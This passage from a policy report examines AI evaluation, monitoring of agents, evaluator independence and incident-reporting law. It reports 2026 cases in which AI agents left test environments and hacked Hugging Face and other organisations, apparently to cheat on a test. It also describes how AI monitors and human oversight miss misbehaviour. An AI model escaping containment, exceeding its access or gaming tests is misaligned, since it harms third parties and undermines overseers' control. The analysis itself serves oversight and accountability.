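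Levy and Perl propose certifying a system in two stages. An authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions, ε, in which the system must meet it. A statistical test then estimates an upper bound on the actual rate, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than δ. For the CV tool, an authority might say that changing an application's layout should move a qualified person off the shortlist in no more than one case in a thousand. By the simple formula above, about 3,000 trials without a failure would be enough.

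Their own, more elaborate test, called RoMA, takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and uses the curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin of error. Neither method requires access to the network's internal workings. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates came within 1 per cent of the exact answer in under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

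The method is much harder to apply to frontier models. When typing errors are simulated, language models' scores often do not follow a bell curve, and in those cases the formal guarantee fails. Levy and Perl's estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth. Chatbots also have no fixed list of wrong answers, and the method excludes deliberate attacks, which are a large part of the concern about the most capable models.

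The aviation threshold creates a further difficulty. Levy and Perl point out that a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples it needs for a threshold of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence. It does, but a margin of error that small requires

ln(100) / (2 × (10<sup>−9</sup>)<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> samples

At a million samples a second, this would take about 73,000 years. Simply counting failures requires far less testing, but still needs about 4.6 billion trials without a failure. Levy and Perl's case study of an emergency braking camera applies the one-in-a-billion threshold only in theory.

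The proposal's first stage is better than its second. It requires a public authority to decide how much failure people should have to accept, and to publish that limit before any testing. Under the current AI Act, the provider largely decides this. An authority could already set a numerical limit for a tool with a narrow job, and for a general-purpose model it could at least set limits for particular dangers, such as how often safeguards may fail against a skilled attacker who has a day to try.

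### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Some of the most important claims companies make can't be reduced to a failure rate. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Outsiders could not check what the company said about this, because the evidence was in internal data and unreleased models. The claim matters because if AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, capabilities could advance faster than companies or governments can respond.

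METR got unusually deep access to Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two to three full-time staff on site between 12 August and 29 October and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to a passage from METR's report quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic shared figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, its analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model.

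METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

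The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. One private indicator implied 1.97. The public statement may have been true, but it would have left readers with too low a number and too much confidence in it.

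The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models were low as of 15 July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that the models appeared to have crossed it. Neither view obliges Anthropic or any authority to act.

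The public can't examine the evidence behind METR's conclusions very well either. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it left out. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts with the same data might disagree.

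### Trade secrets and public evidence

Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. This is a commercial reason, but it is also a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. Few people would want the company to publish a method for training a more powerful model in order to prove that the method works.

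The secrecy is still a problem. Anthropic chose what to remove, and redactions that protect its methods could also hide an embarrassing fact. METR's right to describe the gaps reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a reader who learns that a chart is missing still doesn't know what it showed.

These arguments justify keeping evidence from competitors and the public, but not from a competent authority. Bank supervisors read confidential files every day. The AI Office can demand information from providers and has a duty to protect trade secrets, so it could in principle ask for the redacted material. California receives only the developer's own summaries of risks from internal use. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, but a subpoena would be a clumsy way to get evidence that a regulator could collect routinely.

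Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October, three weeks before METR's assessment came out. According to Dmytro Sizov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), six METR researchers are getting company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data or details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the November assessment, however, Anthropic could still redact anything non-public.

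Anthropic compares METR's presence to that of the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. Both have a desk and a laptop at the company, but a bank examiner works for the government and the bank can't remove her, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Proposals to put government evaluators inside AI companies would change that.

### Narrower access at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme that followed in November is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has six people at the company for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR is examining bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's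 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

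Apollo's publication terms are even more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. A company has some reason to want these terms, because an employee's casual remark may be wrong. But an engineer who knows that a monitoring system often fails will be careful about saying so if the company has to approve the conversation and then confirm the statement. These assessments are likely to be much better at checking data that OpenAI has agreed to share than at discovering problems it has not mentioned.

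### California's list of approved evaluators

California has started to regulate AI evaluators. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* page, the law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system by 1 January 2028 for designating *independent verification organizations*, which are AI auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must write the criteria, set out how it will suspend or remove an organization, and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

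The law expressly does not require anyone to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit to develop or deploy AI in the state. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, argued in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that AI poses significant risks without guardrails and that the federal government is unable or unwilling to assess them. A designation could help buyers, insurers and courts distinguish serious evaluators from consultancies that have merely rebranded. Illinois developers, who will need auditors from the same month, may also find the list of designated organizations useful.

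According to LegiPlex's summary, certification under an earlier version of the law could have given a developer a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which would have helped it in lawsuits. The final law makes an audit relevant in court but not conclusive. That change was sensible, because a liability shield would have encouraged developers to look for the most lenient certifier. But it also removed the main reason to pay for an assessment that the law doesn't require.

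The developer will usually choose and pay the evaluator. SB 813 allows payment at reasonable market rates, but the amount can't depend on the result, and the evaluator must be free of the developer's control. These rules would stop a developer from tying payment to a favorable result, but they would do less about an evaluator's fear of losing next year's contract. Before the financial crisis, credit rating agencies worked for the issuers of the securities they rated, and they gave top grades to many mortgage products that later failed.

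Refusing payment, as METR did at Anthropic, solves only part of the problem, because an unpaid evaluator still needs the company's permission to return. Few groups can do this work. METR has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, investigated agents' behavior in the Hugging Face breach, and, according to its website, gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. An authority that wants a second opinion on METR's findings may struggle to find an equally qualified evaluator that doesn't also depend on the companies for access.

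California could make evaluators less dependent on developers by collecting the developers' fees and assigning the evaluators itself. SB 813 does not do this, and the state won't necessarily see the evaluators' findings either. Each designated organization must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, its funding and changes to its governance, but the law doesn't require it to include any assessment results.

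## Watching systems in use

Even after a thorough evaluation, people use a model for months on tasks that nobody tested. EU law requires two parties to watch what happens, and each catches problems that the other misses. Under *post-market monitoring*, the provider collects data on how a system performs across all its customers. *Human oversight* is the job of someone at the company using the system, such as a bank clerk who can reverse a refusal of credit.

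Suppose the software firm changes the model behind its CV-ranking tool, and the tool starts placing applicants over 50 slightly lower. A recruiter at the supermarket sees only her own shortlists, so she will probably put the change down to chance. The firm could find the pattern in data from 200 customers. But the firm is unlikely to notice that the tool has misread one man's job history. The recruiter can open his CV and put him back on the list.

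### What each duty requires

For high-risk systems, Article 72 of the AI Act covers monitoring by the provider, and Articles 14 and 26 cover human supervision. Companies that sign the Code of Practice make separate monitoring commitments for their most capable general-purpose models.

| | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system | Signatory of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it collects | Data on performance over the system's lifetime | Automatic logs under its control, kept for at least six months | User feedback, bug reports, privacy-preserving analysis of logs and similar evidence |
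| Who reads it | The provider's staff, under a plan the provider writes | A supervisor with the necessary competence, training and authority | The provider's staff |
| What triggers action | Reason to think the system breaks the Act's requirements | An output the supervisor distrusts, or reason to think the use presents a risk | Signs that the provider's risk assessment no longer holds |

The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but no rule sets how often anyone must read the logs or how bad a trend must be before the provider acts. National authorities can ask for the logs but don't receive them routinely. Deployers may supply performance data to the provider. If they don't, a provider whose software runs on its customers' own servers could learn very little.

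Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that a supervisor can understand its limits, spot anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint the supervisor. The Act doesn't require either company to measure how many errors the supervisor catches. Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, report the legal scholar Tristan Radtke's finding that human oversight in practice depends above all on effective tools.

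None of this applies to the hiring tool yet, because the high-risk rules have not started. The duties on general-purpose models do apply, but they include no equivalent of Article 14. A coding agent sold for ordinary programming therefore needs no appointed supervisor under the Act, and still won't after the high-risk rules start. In California, large developers must describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but they can decide how closely to watch for them.

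### How much a supervisor catches

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by making faulty tools seem safe. Green proposes requiring an agency to show evidence that its staff can supervise an algorithm before the agency may use it.

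The best-known difficulty is *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's advice over one's own judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 45 per cent.

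The radiologists were trained specialists who could see the whole image, which is more than most supervisors of AI have. Article 14 addresses automation bias by requiring the provider to enable supervisors to "remain aware" of it. Awareness may help a little, but the radiologists' results suggest that expertise helps more, and even the experts missed over half of the errors.

Frequent permission requests can also make people supervise agents less carefully. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of these requests and that many stopped paying close attention to them over time, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

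The share of dangerous commands that people stop is a better measure of oversight than their overall approval rate, which can be high simply because most commands are harmless. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece from a software vendor, reports figures that Anthropic published alongside a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Human review caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89 per cent.

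Anthropic had a commercial reason to report a poor score for human reviewers, since it was announcing that the automatic mode would become the default. The piece is too generous in calling it the last company with such a reason. Paid testers may also care less about a test task than about their own files. And a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Still, the gap is so wide that these doubts probably don't reverse the result.

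### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each one:

2,000 × 30 seconds = 60,000 seconds ≈ 16.7 hours

Two full-time reviewers could not keep up with one agent. A reviewer who can spare an hour a day would see 120 actions, or 6 per cent of the day's total. If she picks them at random and the agent does one harmful thing that day, she has a 6 per cent chance of even looking at it. The share she sees can shrink quickly, because agents also hand work to other agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes agents that delegate dozens of separate tasks.

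A deployer can have a person review only the actions that matter. If the agent must ask before it makes a payment, deletes data or writes to someone outside the company, the reviewer may have 20 decisions a day, which take her ten minutes, and she can give each one proper thought. This is a sensible use of her time, but the deployer is then sorting actions by risk, much as risk-based regulation sorts systems, and steps that each look harmless can still add up to a leak of customer data.

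*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes three ways humans oversee agents in scientific settings: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering the agent as it goes. An auditor can take her time but can't stop a payment the agent has already made. The choice of practice matters for the law because Article 14's stop button is useful only to someone monitoring in real time, which requires the most attention of the three.

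### When software does the watching

Companies with many agents now use another AI model to monitor them. The monitor reads each agent's actions and often its *chain of thought*, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. It can block an action or alert a person. Human attention is no longer the main constraint, because software can read every action. Oversight then depends mainly on how well the monitor recognises trouble and what people do with its alerts.

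Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes the oversight of agents on the company's own systems among the three things it measures. Junghwan Park's summary for the Korean forum PyTorchKR (2026) gives the results for August. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most used internal platform. Monitors covered 100 per cent of agent activity and blocked 0.002 per cent of it, or one action in 50,000. People reviewed about 50 cases a week.

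Suppose each of those agents took as many actions as the one in the example above. Together they would take 60 million actions a day, and the monitors would block 1,200 of these, or 8,400 a week. Even if all 50 human reviews concerned blocked actions, people would look at only about one in 170 of them. The real volume may be quite different, but human reviewers see only a small fraction of what the agents do, and the software strongly influences which actions they see.

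Full coverage is an achievement, since an unmonitored agent could do anything without anyone knowing, but it means only that every action went through a monitor. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitors missed most of what they should have stopped. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how often the monitors catch misbehaviour that testers have deliberately produced. Park lists that detection rate, along with independent adversarial testing, among the things outside verification would require.

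People who rely on a monitor may also become less watchful. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), where students watched instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer that warned of problems. Students with the computer noticed 59 per cent of the problems it failed to warn about, while those without it noticed 97 per cent. A company that adds a monitor therefore can't assume that its staff will still catch the problems they caught before.

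Speed matters as much as accuracy. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) found a monitoring delay of 30 minutes in AI companies' published material. An agent that takes 2,000 actions over 24 hours would take about 42 in that time. They also found that Anthropic and OpenAI had described their monitoring as happening after an agent finishes a session. Anthropic's later figure for blocked actions suggests that at least some of its checks now come before the action. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* reports that in March an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

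### Models that are harder to monitor

A monitor that works on this year's models may do worse on next year's. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tracked this in its pre-release tests of frontier models. It calls an agent *monitorable* to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2 December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

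The coverage figure is less reassuring than it looks. If a company switches its agents to a new model that is harder to monitor, coverage stays at 100 per cent while the monitor catches a smaller share of bad actions. The blocking rate might even fall, which managers could mistake for good news.

According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026), senior European Commission officials said at the end of July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Commission's Henna Virkkunen as saying that the requests covered "monitoring how models are used", among other matters. The office had found the companies'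 voluntary disclosures insufficient.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission followed up in November, asking both companies how they had changed their safety practices and requesting information on reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These are good questions, but the Commission asked them only after something had gone wrong. Neither company had a standing duty to tell the office that its monitors were becoming less effective on newer models.

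### Collecting figures instead of assurances

A company can truthfully state in its safety framework that it monitors its agents, even as the monitoring gets steadily worse for years. Carlucci and colleagues show how this could happen by applying engineering methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a generic AI company that they reconstructed from public documents. In their account, staff grant exceptions to the agents' restrictions and rarely withdraw them. They also delete alert rules that have never caught anything. The agents write more and more code, but the number of human reviewers stays the same. Each decision is reasonable and nothing breaks, but all the controls weaken at the same time.

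They also found that companies' published documents didn't say who does some of the most important jobs. The documents named someone who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could reduce, pause or restrict it. The companies may well have such people, but an authority couldn't tell from the documents.

Carlucci and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators consider requiring operating figures at regular intervals, as well as descriptions of safeguards. The table lists most of the figures they propose, along with the detection rate Park mentions.

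| Figure | What an authority would learn | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring coverage | How much agent activity any monitor sees | Whether the monitor recognises trouble |
| Detection rate on known misbehaviour | How good the monitor is | Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody tested |
| Time from alert to intervention | Whether staff can act before harm spreads | Problems that raise no alert |
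| AI-written code compared with reviewers' capacity | Whether human review is keeping up | Errors that careful reviewers also miss |
| Number and age of exceptions to restrictions | Whether controls are loosening | Which exceptions are dangerous |

Coverage, detection rate and response time need to be reported together, as two hypothetical companies show. The first monitors all of its agents' activity and catches 60 per cent of test misbehaviour. The second monitors 95 per cent of activity and catches 90 per cent of the misbehaviour it sees, or about 86 per cent overall if misbehaviour is spread evenly. The first company looks better on coverage alone, but it catches less misbehaviour. Its oversight would be weaker still if it took 40 minutes to respond to an alert and the second company took five.

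Some of these figures, particularly a list of exceptions, could help an attacker. Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing only aggregate or redacted numbers and sending the full data confidentially to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

A harder objection is that companies will manipulate the numbers. A firm could count a very shallow check as coverage, or shorten its average response time by raising fewer alerts. Regulators would have to define each figure and let outsiders run unannounced detection tests, much as airport inspectors send dummy weapons through scanners. Nobody has yet shown that these are the right figures, either. Carlucci and colleagues worked without companies' internal data and present their findings as hazards to check, so they can't say which hazards occur in practice.

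The proposal is still worth adopting, since it would require little extra work from the largest developers. Anthropic already produces several of these numbers. The AI Office could ask for them now using its power to request information, but a fixed schedule would let the office see a decline before an incident. Reporting the same figure every quarter would be more useful than a single figure from August 2026, because it would show whether oversight is keeping pace with the number of agents.

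### Monitoring before there is a market

The AI Act's monitoring duties are weakest when a company uses AI to work on its own systems, as Anthropic did with its 30,000 agents. Post-market monitoring under Article 72 begins only once a product is on the market, and the rules on human supervision don't cover ordinary coding agents. The Act's preamble also excludes a provider's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

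It is debatable whether that exception covers a model that helps build the company's next product. A model headed for release is easier to bring under the Act than one the company never intends to sell. According to Bot Mutiny, legal experts already dispute whether the Act covers the incidents that the AI Office is asking about.

The American state laws cover internal use through developers' safety frameworks and periodic risk summaries. A developer could include its monitoring figures in these summaries, but it could also write only that it has assessed the risk and found it low.

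The gap matters because agents inside an AI company can have unusual access. Carlucci and colleagues point out that some may be able to change the company's code and infrastructure, and potentially the systems that train and evaluate them. The supermarket's agent can spoil a shortlist, but an agent inside a developer could, in the worst case, weaken the tests its successors must pass. The supermarket would later buy a product built on those successors.

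For now, the public and most authorities depend on what developers choose to reveal. Anthropic plans to have embedded outside evaluators monitor key figures it publishes, which would make those figures more credible. But the company can stop publishing them at any time, and its competitors don't have to publish similar figures.

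## Incident reporting and the AI agent breaches of 2026

A public authority can count on hearing about a dangerous failure inside an AI company only if the law requires the company to report it. The new reporting duties had their first serious trial in the summer of 2026, when agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. The attacks caused no known deaths or injuries, which mattered a great deal legally because the American definitions of a reportable incident mostly depend on someone getting hurt.

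As late as July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI systems, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed in January 2026, and reporting duties in New York and Illinois start in January 2027.

### What each law makes reportable

| Rule | Reportable event | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
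|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" | Providers of systemic-risk models, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| Code of Practice | The same, and also a "serious cybersecurity breach" | Signatories with such models, to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
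| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Essentially as in California | Developers, to the new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Essentially as in California | Developers, to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours |

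Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to someone's health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or "serious harm to property or the environment". The law firm notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined, and companies have complained about this. But the thresholds are fairly low, since a single death is enough and no minimum sum applies to property damage.

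The Commission has published a form for these reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without that assurance, a cautious company lawyer would probably advise against reporting doubtful cases.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
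- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury";
- a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

California's threshold for a catastrophic risk, mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, is about as high as New York's. One strange result is that if a foreign government copied the weights of the most capable model in California, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft unless it led to injury or catastrophic harm.

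### The breaches and how they came to light

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, published a security notice on 16 July 2026. It had detected and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to the police, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

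During a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI, the models left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. GMF's *AI Outwits Its Guardrails* reports that the models also attacked four other publicly available services.

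The known harm was modest, though two machine-written summaries in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents seem to disagree about it. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) records that no customer data was stolen, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) lists disruption and the removal of data. Both could be true, since companies also hold data that does not belong to their customers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

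Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its own Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests (Foo 2026, reporting for Reuters).

OpenAI published a technical report on its breach and allowed an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may misbehave. METR published an account on 26 August. No law required OpenAI to admit the investigators, so the public has their evidence only because the company chose to let them in. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, had complained earlier that almost everything known about the breach came from the company that caused it. Anthropic also published an assessment of its own incidents.

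Technical details came out at Black Hat, a security conference, in early August. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes from them that many copies of the models had shared their methods of attack, so the popular picture of a single rogue agent is wrong. He also doubts that reading models' working notes would offer much protection, because a monitor may spot trouble in one run and still fail to raise a useful alert across millions. The victim found the intrusion independently, which is a poor sign for a reporting system that relies on the developer to notice first.

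More cases surfaced in the autumn. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two, and Euractiv's September report, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, covers a third.

| Developer | What its agents did | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI emailed a general public inbox of the Australian government a month after discovering the breach |
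| Google | Hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing Gemini | Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment |
| OpenAI | Targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May | Independent security researchers published their findings in September |

OpenAI disputes part of the last case. It said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

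The month-long delay in Australia is twice California's normal deadline and about ten times New York's. But the deadlines apply only to reportable events, and Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the American definition of one.

### Why California did not require a report

According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California said that the Hugging Face breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, because they left their test environment and attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack. But under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. This one caused neither, which is almost certainly why it fell below the threshold.

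The rule on weights doesn't apply for the same reason, and also because nobody broke into OpenAI's models. The rule on catastrophic harm doesn't apply either, because the harm was far below its threshold.

Only the rule on deception could apply without any injury, so it offers the best argument for a report. Leaving a test environment to cheat looks like subverting the developer's controls, but a model can break through a barrier without deceiving anyone. The exception for tests may not exempt OpenAI from reporting, because it covers tests meant to elicit deception of the developer, whereas a cybersecurity test is meant to elicit hacking.

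Even then, a report would be due only if the behaviour showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An official seeking the report could have argued that models able to break into a working platform without being asked show such a risk. The argument is reasonable, but the state evidently did not accept it.

If OpenAI's models were below SB 53's compute threshold, they were outside the reporting duty whatever they did.

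OpenAI has asked for SB 53 to be extended to models still in training or evaluation. That change alone would probably not have made the Hugging Face breach reportable, because the definition of a critical safety incident does not depend on whether the developer has released the model. Legislators would also have to change the injury requirement.

### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its stricter predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Eight of California's members of Congress had, unusually, intervened over SB 1047. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047, which would have covered the hack.

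The text of SB 1047 mostly supports Wiener. The bill would have given a developer 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about an "artificial intelligence safety incident", meaning an event that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways. Two of the four fit the Hugging Face breach well: a model autonomously doing something other than what its user requested, and a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls".

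A critical harm under SB 1047 was about as extreme as a catastrophe under SB 53. The main examples were mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. The important difference is that SB 1047 required a developer to report an event that made such harm more likely, even if the harm did not happen.

OpenAI could have replied that the breach did not make harm more likely and only revealed what its models could already do. But a company could say the same of almost any escape, and the reporting duty would then cover hardly anything. A better defence is that an attack on a site for sharing AI models came nowhere near causing mass casualties. An Attorney General would have had to argue that the same conduct aimed at a hospital or a power company could have been far worse, and it is unclear whether a court would have agreed.

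The bill also had a compute threshold, and initially covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million. As Anthropic's recent models show, a frontier model does not necessarily qualify.

Wiener is probably right that SB 1047 would have required a report, but it is much less clear that the bill would have prevented the breach. Its ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm did not apply to use solely for training or reasonable evaluation, and the models were being evaluated when they escaped. Before training began, developers would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down completely. These duties might have led OpenAI to build a stronger test environment.

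New York made a similar change. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature first passed also required companies to report events that gave evidence of increased risk, but the final law adopted California's narrower definition. From January 2027, New York will therefore have one of the world's fastest reporting deadlines for a kind of event that may hardly ever occur.

### The European definition and the research exemption

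European lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach was a serious incident. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover it, because the breach caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), which they link to, instead concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

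The Code of Practice strengthens the case for reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, and its five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines also treat such breaches as serious incidents. But as Fischer and Presta point out, the guidelines are not binding, and the Code is voluntary. A company that rejected both could still argue that a cyberattack is reportable only if it leads to one of the four results listed in the Act.

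Some breaches would meet the Act's own definition anyway. For example, an agent might escape from a test and copy the medical records of 2,000 people from a clinic in Lyon. Even if nobody is injured and the clinic stays open, the breach may well infringe EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. California would not require a report of this breach unless the deception rule applied.

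Another dispute is whether the AI Act covers testing at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Küsters argues that the Hugging Face breach therefore probably falls outside the reporting duty. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) calls the position unclear when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems, and reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to update the Act.

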